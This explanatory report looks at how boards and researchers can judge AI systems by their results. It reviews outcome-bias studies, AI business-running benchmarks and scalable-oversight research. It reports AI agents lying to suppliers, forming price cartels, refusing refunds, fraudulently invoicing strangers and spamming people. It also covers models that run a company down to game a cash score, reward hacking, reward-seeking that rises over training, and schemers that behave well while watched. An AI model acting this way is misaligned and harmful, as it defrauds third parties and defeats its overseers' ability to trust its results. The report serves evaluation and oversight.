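Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could stay consistent by remembering an earlier answer. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. The replication used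 only this scenario, so it shows that the effect is real but not how large it is in other scenarios.

Most of the students whom Baron and Hershey questioned thought outcomes were irrelevant, but only 44 of the online participants in the replication said they shouldn't take the outcome into account. Those 44 still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. Reminding board members about luck might not change their ratings much if they think the outcome should count, as most of the other participants did.

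### When a result should change a director's mind

People who judge decisions by their results would often be right to do so outside the experiment. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is useful evidence when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision maker has a reason to mislead the judge. They gave their subjects all the relevant facts to rule this out. The manufacturer's directors, unlike those subjects, can't follow the analysis behind the system's proposals, so results can be useful evidence for them.

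Suppose half of the system's proposals rest on sound analysis and succeed 75 percent of the time, while the other half rest on flawed analysis and succeed 50 percent of the time. A director who can't tell them apart should raise her estimate of the chance that a proposal's analysis was sound from 50 to 60 percent if the proposal succeeds, and lower it to 33 percent if it fails. A reviewer who has already established that the analysis was sound should not change his mind in either case, so results should affect a director's judgment more when she understands less of the analysis.

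The experiments show that people react to results they should ignore, but not whether directors overreact to results that do contain information. To test that, researchers need a setting where they know roughly how much evidence a result provides.

### Winning and losing by one point

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how professional basketball coaches change their strategy after a game. A team that loses by 20 points probably has problems that a team that wins by 20 doesn't, so its coach has good reason to change something. But teams that lose by one point are about as good as teams that win by one, and a single lucky shot can decide the game, so the result is almost random. If coaches make more changes after one-point losses than after one-point wins, they must be reacting to the loss itself, because they have learned nothing else that would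 justify the difference.

Price's *The Blame Game*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that in data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, though the teams' winning records over the five games before and after were nearly identical. Coaches also reacted to how well opponents shot free throws, which coaches can't control. If opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters.

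BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a press release from the researchers' university, says that coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. That gap is bigger than 17 percent, though rounding could explain much of the difference. The researchers estimate that each team lost about one more game a season because of the hasty changes.

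The result has held up fairly well. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and American football, although it has weakened over time in some cases. A 2011 draft by Lefgren, Platt and Price, which used 5,661 football games, found that coaches changed their offensive strategy in response to failures by the defense.

In their model of the bias, a coach first updates his confidence in a strategy using the exact score, as he should, and then counts the win or loss as further evidence, although the score already includes it. Suppose the manufacturer's board has a target of $300 million in merger savings and, after seeing the exact figure, puts the odds that the strategy is right at 1.5 to 1. If savings were $301 million, a biased board might double those odds to 3 to 1 and keep the strategy. If savings were $299 million,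 it might halve them to 0.75 to 1 and drop the strategy. Had the odds started at 9 to 1, a narrow miss would leave them at 4.5 to 1, and the board would still keep the strategy. The bias therefore does the most harm when directors are nearly undecided, as they often will be about a strategy they can't follow.

The coaches may not be biased, however. If owners and fans blame them for every loss, changing the line-up may be a sensible way to show that they are responding. The data can't easily separate a coach's own bias from his response to his employer's bias. A board should worry about both, since management may also abandon good strategies to satisfy directors.

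Platt advises employers to look at how far somebody missed a target. Directors can do this without understanding the strategy by asking for the savings figure instead of just whether the target was met. They should still be suspicious of figures just above the target, because managers, unlike basketball teams, can often arrange to succeed narrowly.

### Answering for results or for the method

How a board judges management also affects how management thinks. Psychologists compare outcome accountability, where people expect to answer for their results, with process accountability, where they expect to justify how they decided. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports that most researchers in the field have preferred process accountability.

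Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. Having to justify their method improved participants' probability estimates, while having to answer for results, known as outcome accountability, led to less complex thinking. They compare outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit, which adds pressure but gives no guidance. In other experiments, outcome accountability made people less attentive and more inclined to stick with failing investments.

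The advantage seems to depend on the task. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people learned to predict a number from several clues. In the simple tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the number, as if every overlapping factory saved a merged company the same sum. In the complex tasks, a clue's effect depended on the other clues, as if overlapping factories saved money only when customers stayed.

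Process accountability gave better judgments than outcome accountability in the simple tasks but not in the complex ones. The proposed explanation is that people solve simple tasks by working out a rule, and having to justify themselves makes them more careful. They solve complex tasks by remembering similar cases, and justification doesn't improve their memory. A takeover is probably more like the complex tasks, so asking managers to explain themselves may improve their judgment less than a board would hope, though their explanations can still give the board information.

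Later results are mixed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit from process accountability. In *How to improve project funding decisions*, van Rinsum (2020) used eye-tracking to study a more complex financial task and found that focusing on process produced better decisions than focusing on outcomes. But he also warns that people who must justify everything may be overloaded with information and concentrate on unimportant details. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment in which managers predicted how much consumers would like 12 advertisements, accountability did not reliably help. Accountability can also make it harder for a diverse group to agree, which matters for a board.

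### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and the researchers knew the right answers and the best way to reach them. Chang and colleagues ran a much longer test in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. More than a thousand volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

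The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, for how well they followed guidelines on good forecasting, for both, or for neither. Those accountable only for accuracy received the same guidelines but weren't judged on following them.

All three kinds of accountability improved accuracy. Outcome accountability improved it more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time, probably because people who answer only for results can experiment and keep whatever works, while people who answer for their method stick to the guidelines even after conditions change. But forecasters in the process group explained their reasoning in ways that were more useful to others, so people who read their comments became more accurate. Forecasters who were accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome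 group.

Forecasters under outcome accountability needed frequent results to learn from. If the manufacturer made four acquisitions a year and each took five years to judge, it would need about 39 years to see 137 results. The tournament is therefore a reasonable argument for judging the pricing system by its results, but a poor one for judging acquisitions that way. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that any comparison of process and outcome accountability depends on the quality of the guidelines. A board with better rules for assessing mergers might benefit more from process accountability than the tournament's forecasters did.

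Judging decisions by their method can lead people to follow procedure for its own sake. Research by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2016) suggests that people who must follow clear guidelines tend to fall back on standard practice because it takes little effort. It also gives them an excuse if the decision fails, since they can say they followed best practice. An AI system may not benefit from an excuse, but the executives and directors who approve its proposals do. They may prefer a checklist that protects them to a review that could find a mistake.

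### Trust in an adviser after it makes a mistake

A board must also decide how much to trust an AI system after seeing its record. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person. The model's errors seemed to influence them more than the person's larger ones. Directors who react this way might dismiss the manufacturer's system over its three failed purchases without asking how many a human team would have got wrong.

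People may also ignore a good record because they overrate their own judgment. In three experiments published in 2005, Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77 percent of the time, but they seldom did, and their predictions were less accurate than the equation's. Telling them which of their answers were wrong did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did basic feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. A more thorough version of that feedback did reduce it, and also led them to use the equation more.

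Both studies used statistical models that gave answers without explaining them. A modern AI system can also explain why a purchase failed, and directors who can't check the explanation may find it convincing. Their trust might then fall too little after a failure instead of too much. The executives who say they trust AI's business advice more than their colleagues' don't seem to share the participants' reluctance. A board can guard against both errors by comparing the system with the best available alternative on the same decisions, and by deciding in advance what record would lead it to replace the system.

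### From students and coaches to directors

Students and online volunteers have little at stake when they rate an imaginary physician. Directors are more experienced and discuss their decisions as a group, and both might reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study of medical decisions in which the bias was weaker among senior people. But basketball coaches are experts who risk their jobs, and they still overreact to narrow losses.

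In a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst, students chose between two investments, one of which had a clearly higher expected return. After a bad result, 23 percent switched to the worse investment, compared with 2 percent after a good result. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) found that people's trust in financial agents depended on outcomes even when chance alone determined them.

The evidence closest to a board's decision comes from European football clubs, which hire and dismiss managers. Researchers can separate luck from performance by estimating how many goals a team would normally have scored, given the quality of its chances. Flepp and Franck (2021) did this and found that clubs sometimes replaced managers after a run of bad luck. Jedelhauser and colleagues (2025) found that dismissals were more likely after bad luck across the five main European leagues. Company boards similarly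 dismiss chief executives more often when the whole industry does badly. A company board probably finds it harder to recognize bad luck than a football club does, because the club gets a result every week and can watch every match, while the board has fewer results and sees less of the work.

Knowing about outcome bias didn't protect Baron and Hershey's students, so warning directors about it probably won't be enough. A board could have a reviewer grade each proposal before anyone knows the result, then reread the grade once the result is known. For the manufacturer's twelve earlier purchases, the board could give the original proposals to an outside reviewer without revealing which three had failed. This works only if the reviewer can follow a useful part of the analysis and hasn't already heard how the purchases turned out.

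## Trials in which AI systems run businesses

A company's board seldom learns what the company's figures leave out. In trials where AI systems run small businesses, researchers keep the emails, notes and transactions, so they can compare the final figure with what happened during the trial. They can also consider what an owner who saw only that figure would have concluded.

In an early trial, a 2024 simulation from Cambridge, OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a car company. It did better than most human players on measures such as profit, but a virtual board dismissed it after it handled market shocks badly. The trials of 2026 use far stronger models.

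### A software company scored on its cash

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives an AI agent a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, complaints and cancellations. Competitors improve their products over time, and the economy rises and falls. The company goes bankrupt if its cash drops below zero. Otherwise the agent's score is the cash the company holds on day 500.

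The first version, from June 2026, tested ten models three times each, and eight of them went bankrupt at least once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best run, ending with $27.8 million, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with $21.3 million. The ranking left out GPT-5.5's other two runs, which both ended in bankruptcy, while Opus 4.8 survived all three of its runs.

A July revision included newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt near day 190 in the other two. GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000, down from $21.3 million. The drop could be due to a change in the simulation, or to luck, since GPT-5.5 had often failed the first time.

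All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events, so the agent faced largely the same market each time. The difference between $11.3 million and bankruptcy must have come mostly from the agent's own choices, which vary because language models generate text partly at random. Comparing managers with their peers would not correct for this kind of luck.

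If a bankrupt company is worth nothing, the three runs were worth $3.8 million on average, almost four times the starting cash. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of such companies might be delighted with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a board has only one company, which would either make a large gain or go bankrupt. Three runs are also too few to estimate the risk, because two bankruptcies out of three are statistically compatible with a true bankruptcy rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

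### Checking partway through

An owner who judged the systems by their early results could easily have dismissed the wrong one. In its best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had spent the company's cash down from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, mostly to attract customers and improve the product, but it finished with $12.6 million. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through its best completed run and finished with $33,000. A bonus based on the $6.58 million would have rewarded a strategy that later lost nearly all of it.

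Results come much sooner in the simulation than after the manufacturer's purchase, because the simulation's customers pay monthly and its research projects take days or weeks. Even so, interim cash made some strategies look better than they were and others look worse. Five years of merger results would probably include longer misleading periods, since integration costs come before the savings.

Each week, Chen and colleagues also had the agents forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead, which gave a more useful early measure. Over the first four weeks, Opus 4.8's forecasts had the smallest average error, and the stronger models generally forecast better than the weaker ones. Directors could use a check like this without following the analysis, and they would have the first results within a month.

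The evidence that accurate cash forecasts are a sign of skill is thin. It comes from one market and a handful of strong models, and the researchers looked at several possible signs, including how often an agent wrote the word "if" in its notes, a rough measure of planning for different scenarios. That measure would fail as soon as it became a target (Goodhart's law), since an agent can write "if" as often as it likes. Cash forecasts are harder to fake, but management has some control over cash. An agent that predicted $800,000 and is heading for $900,000 can spend the difference on advertising to make its forecast come true. Forecasts of things that management doesn't control, such as a competitor's next price, would be safer.

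Directors could avoid waiting for results by grading the plan itself. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate benchmark, also called CEO-Bench. A model reads conflicting advice from four executives and moves money between a company's business units. Fixed rules then score the plan on criteria such as whether it weighs all the advice and is suitably bold for the company's condition.

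The five models tested, all small or old, were better at producing valid plans than at judging how bold to be. But three of the five scored higher on the scenarios meant to be hardest than on the easy ones, which suggests the scores are noisy or the rules reward something other than skill. A high score shows a plan fits the researchers' idea of good strategy, but the benchmark doesn't test whether such plans earn more money.

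### Plenty of cash and no customers

In its $27.8 million run, Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation. Its notes describe a deliberate switch to "harvesting", in which it cut spending and preserved its cash. In the July revision, two of the three most successful runs also lost all their customers before the end. The score didn't penalize this because it counted only cash.

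Running a company down is a sensible response to that score, because the simulated company has no value on day 501. The ranking could easily be wrong for a real owner. GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout its $21.3 million run. If the remaining business could have been sold for more than $6.5 million, its owner would have been better off than the owner of Opus 4.8's company.

The manufacturer's board would create the same problem if it decided whether to renew the system's contract based on five years of profit. In the fifth year, the system could raise profit by cutting research and letting machinery wear out. Directors could notice this without understanding the strategy if they asked for customer numbers and the age of the machines alongside the profit. An auditor could also estimate what the business would sell for.

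### The fixed rule that beat newer models

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a simple rule that uses no language model while it runs. The rule sets prices once, concentrates on one group of customers, spends fixed amounts on advertising and product development, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It ended with $15.76 million, more than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol made in their best runs. An owner who saw only the final cash might conclude that the company did not need an AI system.

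But the researchers chose this rule by running 24 versions on the same seed that they used for the agents and keeping the best. The versions combined two price lists, two choices of customers, three levels of spending and two cash reserves. The rule also had the best advertising channel for its customers built in, whereas the agents had to work this out from sales data. Its $15.76 million is therefore an in-sample backtest result, and a fair comparison would use a new seed and a rule without that information.

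The agents' results also depend on the software around the model. When Chen and colleagues ran the same models in their developers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, the agents acted less often and made less money. For the purpose of judging results, a company that changes this software has partly changed its management, even if the model's name stays the same.

### Vending machines: the balance and the behavior

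CEO-Bench can show that a company ran out of customers, but those customers are simulated with equations, and an agent has few opportunities to cheat them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, gives agents more opportunities to cheat in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. For one simulated year, it finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

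In other games, called the arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how recent models behaved in both versions. The balances here are averages from the solo runs:

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
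| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Profit didn't consistently rise or fall with conduct. The models with the cleanest reported conduct are at the top and bottom of the table, though six models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol differ by about $1,100, roughly the margin of ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. An owner who saw only their balances would have had little reason to prefer either one, and no sign that one was lying to suppliers.

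Opus 5.5 had a lower balance than Opus 5, but giving up cartels cannot explain the difference. The balances come from solo runs, in which there were no rivals to collude with.

Good results in one business don't guarantee good results in another either. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar best runs in CEO-Bench, but on Vending-Bench Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 and GPT-5.6 Sol about $9,600. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best run in the first version of CEO-Bench, was not among the top ten on the vending leaderboard in September 2026. The models ranked differently on the two tasks even though both involve pricing, buying and customers. The manufacturer's board should be at least this cautious about treating a record in pricing as evidence of skill in acquisitions.

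### How a lie becomes profit

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

If Opus 5.5 bought 3,000 sodas at the lower price, the first lie would save it $1,050, about a ninth of its average final balance. An owner would see lower costs and might praise the negotiating. As with cancelling a factory's insurance, the risks might not show up for years. They include a lawsuit or suppliers refusing to deal with the company.

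Vending-Bench may exaggerate how profitable lying is. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the supplier and may reward promises that a real business wouldn't believe. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice. But real suppliers also fall for invented quotes, so a board can't tell from the simulated profits whether lying would be profitable in its own industry.

Andon Labs had to look beyond the bank balance to find the lies. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The manufacturer's auditors could similarly check the system's emails to suppliers against the company's invoices. They would need to know what the company had paid for steel, but not why the system wanted to buy it from a particular supplier in a particular month.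 This seems one of the most practical checks for directors who can't follow the strategy, and another AI system could apply it to every email.

### Agreeing on a price, then undercutting it

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes an earlier arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated head office and asked it to punish Opus 5.

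In most countries, it is illegal for competitors to agree on a minimum price, whether or not they keep to it. An owner looking only at sales might have admired the pricing, but a company's fine for a cartel can exceed what the cartel earned and may come years later.

The head office answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did. So the game shows how the models behaved when their supervisor ignored them. That is useful for directors to know, but the models may behave differently under an active board. All the models in the table had a strong instruction to make money. GPT-6 Astra made money without lying, so the instruction alone doesn't explain why the others lied.

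The models may also have behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. The Vending-Bench instructions mention an evaluation at the end of the year, and the models in the arena game knew that their rivals were AI systems. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in a real company, or worse if it concludes that the suppliers aren't real and nobody can be hurt. A board therefore can't assume that either Astra's honesty or Sol's dishonesty would carry over to a real business.

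### Trials with real money

Trials with real customers and real bank accounts remove some of these doubts. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours, $350, a computer and an email account to grow an existing iPhone app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

How well the business appears to have done depends on which figure the owner looks at. The number of users rose by 8 percent, but cash fell by $99.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, presumably because it includes the cost of running the model. A company that books its AI costs in a technology department's budget and the revenue elsewhere could make the same business look much healthier than it is.

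Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the trial with seven models. Each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, and running them cost about $2,800, more than the combined $2,100 they had started with.

One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to bill strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. A third, running on Muse, was inactive for more than 40 hours straight.

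If the owner had judged the agents by the value of their invoices, the Qwen agent would have looked like a huge success, with sales of 41 times its starting money. Judging them by their bank balances would have avoided this mistake, but only because nobody paid. If the strangers it billed had paid 3 percent of the total, the Qwen agent would have collected about $373, more revenue than the other six agents combined, and would have ranked first by cash despite the fraud. To catch the fraud, the owner would have to ask a few of the people billed whether they had ordered anything.

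### Losing the least by selling nothing

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, had newer models invent and run 15 real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that the agents had no human help. They were not allowed to contact strangers unprompted, they had to give refunds easily, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. All of them lost money:

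| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, though an agent that left all $1,000 in the bank would have beaten it. According to Faisal, Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service, which probably limited what it could set up.

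These results give an owner little basis for choosing either Astra, which ranked first, or Fable, which had the highest sales. Losses varied a lot from business to business, and the gap between Astra and Fable has a t-statistic of only about 1.3. More than half of Fable's total loss came from a business that printed funeral programs, which lost $503, and one that offered calls or visits from Santa Claus, which lost $177. The gap between Astra and Gemini is clearer, with a t-statistic of about 3.1, but it mainly reflects Gemini's higher spending on businesses that hardly anyone bought from.

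The trial was also far too short to show whether any of these businesses could succeed. Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours. A new company usually spends money before it earns any, so a short trial scored on profit favors whichever agent does least. A longer trial would give early spending time to pay off but, as the CEO-Bench runs show, would also give a promising business more time to collapse.

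A board could copy MMM-Bench's ban on contacting strangers more easily than any other part of the benchmark. The ban prohibits mass emails like those in the Bottleneck Labs trial, and an auditor can check compliance without judging the business ideas. It is unclear whether the ban changed the agents' behavior, because the two trials used different models.

The results of a longer-running business can conflict too. In one week of May 2026, press reports described an AI-run café in Stockholm both as booming and as failing, depending on which measure they used. Both could be true, since a new café can be full every morning and still spend more on food, wages and rent than it takes in. If directors let management choose which figure to present, they would probably hear about the number of customers rather than the losses.

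### Running the trial a hundred times

The published trials are small partly because they were designed to compare many models. A company that has already chosen its system could run it far more times. In the first version of CEO-Bench, the best run of Opus 4.8 cost $213 in model fees, and the best run of GPT-5.5 cost $200. A hundred runs at that price would cost about $20,000, which is trivial compared with a $4 billion purchase.

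If the system went bankrupt in 67 of 100 runs, the board could be fairly confident that the true bankruptcy rate in that simulation was between about 57 and 76 percent, a far narrower range than three runs allow. The board should use a different seed for each run, so that it doesn't choose a system that happens to suit one market. It should also look at the whole spread of results, including the worst, because ranking systems by their best run hides the failures that would matter most to a company that gets only one attempt.

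The directors could also vary the instructions. In half the runs, they could tell the system only to maximize profit, and in the other half, to do so without deceiving suppliers, fixing prices or running down the business. Auditors could then check the emails in both halves and compare the profits. The board could use these findings to estimate how far the system's results depend on conduct the company couldn't defend in public. However, a system that recognizes the simulation may follow the rules more carefully there than in the real business.

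Running a simulation more times can't make up for what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues reduce the company's product to a single measure of quality and leave out compliance, security and fundraising. A simulation of the manufacturer's merger would need to include competition authorities, the rival's largest customers and its engineers, and someone would have to decide how each reacts. If the simulated engineers never resign, the board can't learn what happens when the real ones do, even from a hundred successful simulated mergers.

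## Research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their judges

AI developers face the same problem as the manufacturer. They train systems by scoring the systems' work, and some of that work is already too long or too hard for the scorers to check. Researchers have therefore spent several years on scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate unaided. Unlike a board, researchers can set tasks with known answers, hide the answers from the judge and count the judge's mistakes.

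### A child who has to hire a chief executive

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares people overseeing more capable AI systems to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't check references and has to rely on interviews or work trials. The candidates include "saints", who want to look after the child's interests; "sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short run; and "schemers", who want the company's money and power for themselves.

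The child could ask the candidates to explain their strategies and hire the one who makes the most sense, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that sounds good. The child could instead let each candidate run the company for a while and hire whoever put the most money in the bank. Cotra argues that this fails too, because a sycophant may have raised the balance in ways that do damage later, and a schemer will do excellent work until the trial is over.

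A schemer is a harder problem than luck or hidden risk. With a longer record, directors can eventually identify an unskilled manager, but a schemer has a reason to behave well for the whole period the record covers.

The analogy leaves out much of what a board has, such as auditors and the power to dismiss management later. Cotra also gives the optimists' replies that advanced systems may not have long-term goals, that training may produce honest systems more easily than scheming ones, and that developers could reward some systems for reporting others' misconduct.

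Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a slower failure that doesn't require anyone to scheme. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and AI lets them try far more strategies. They therefore get better at meeting measurable goals faster than at meeting the goals those measures stand for. Companies pursue profit at first mostly by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People fix the measures for a while, but eventually this becomes too complicated for them, and they leave it to trial and error as well.

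Both essays are arguments rather than evidence, and both predate the systems that companies now use. Later experiments have tested parts of them.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Under outcome supervision, the score depends only on the final answer. Under process supervision, a person or another model also scores each step of the reasoning. Choosing between these methods resembles choosing whether to judge a strategy by its results or by its reasoning.

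In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school mathematics problems with feedback on either the final answer (outcome supervision) or each reasoning step. Both methods produced about the same share of correct answers, and outcome supervision needed far less human labeling. But feedback on the steps reduced the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning. That share fell to 3.4 percent, from 14 percent in the best earlier work.

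In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that judging individual steps had a clearer advantage over judging final answers on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of steps and used them to train a model that picked the best of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct one for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on final answers.

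Developers nevertheless went back to judging models by outcomes, because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics or programming problem with very little computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek largely used this method to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, and reported that models that score individual reasoning steps took a lot of resources to maintain and were easy to game.

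More recent work suggests that rewarding outcomes alone can teach a model to check reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small model read a solution, think about it, mark each step as valid or not, and predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only the prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score for finding the first faulty step rose from 60 to 85 out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, scored 79.

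The method works because finding the mistake is often the easiest way to predict whether an answer is right. In one solution, the writer had to raise zero to a very large power, confused this with raising a number to the power of zero, and got 1 instead of 0. A checker that notices the confusion correctly predicts that the answer is wrong and earns the reward.

Fan and colleagues also work out that this should fail if the model can guess the outcome from superficial features, if training does not improve its predictions, if it is too weak to reason step by step, or if good steps do not reliably lead to good outcomes. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools and deals with customers, the same model found 44 percent of first errors before the same training and only 49 percent after it.

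A merger has the last of these problems, because it can fail even when the analysis behind it is sound. Suppose again that half of the system's proposals rest on sound analysis and succeed 75 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 50 percent of the time. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each merger result provides about 0.05 bits about whether the analysis was sound. If half of the solutions to a mathematics problem are wrong, and a solution's answer is right only when every step is, marking the answer provides a full bit about whether the reasoning was sound. The board would need at least twenty mergers to learn as much about the reasoning as a developer learns from one marked answer.

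### What a system learns from its grader

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives everyday examples of reward hacking by current systems, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program and playing down problems. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four games with loopholes, one of which involved a proxy measure. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

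Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high score and acts on that. A program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles, because this collected more points than finishing the race, was reward hacking even though it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a test, decides that the grader would probably catch it and solves the problem honestly is reward-seeking without reward hacking. A board could not tell that model from an honest one by its results.

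Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that acts on its developer's preferences. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then worked on a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise less often than the second if the model acts on its developer's preferences, and more often if it seeks reward.

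The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

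This experiment is perhaps the closest so far to a board that judges by results, because it changes only what the system believes its judge rewards. The late version of o3 broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A system like this might keep honest accounts if it believed that the board rewarded them, but it would not have that reason when it expected nobody to check.

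The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they are not what a customer would buy, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The finding also may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This is one small replication on a different model, but it is evidence against treating reward-seeking as an inevitable result of training on outcomes.

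### Why a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for how training makes a trait more or less common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

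change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

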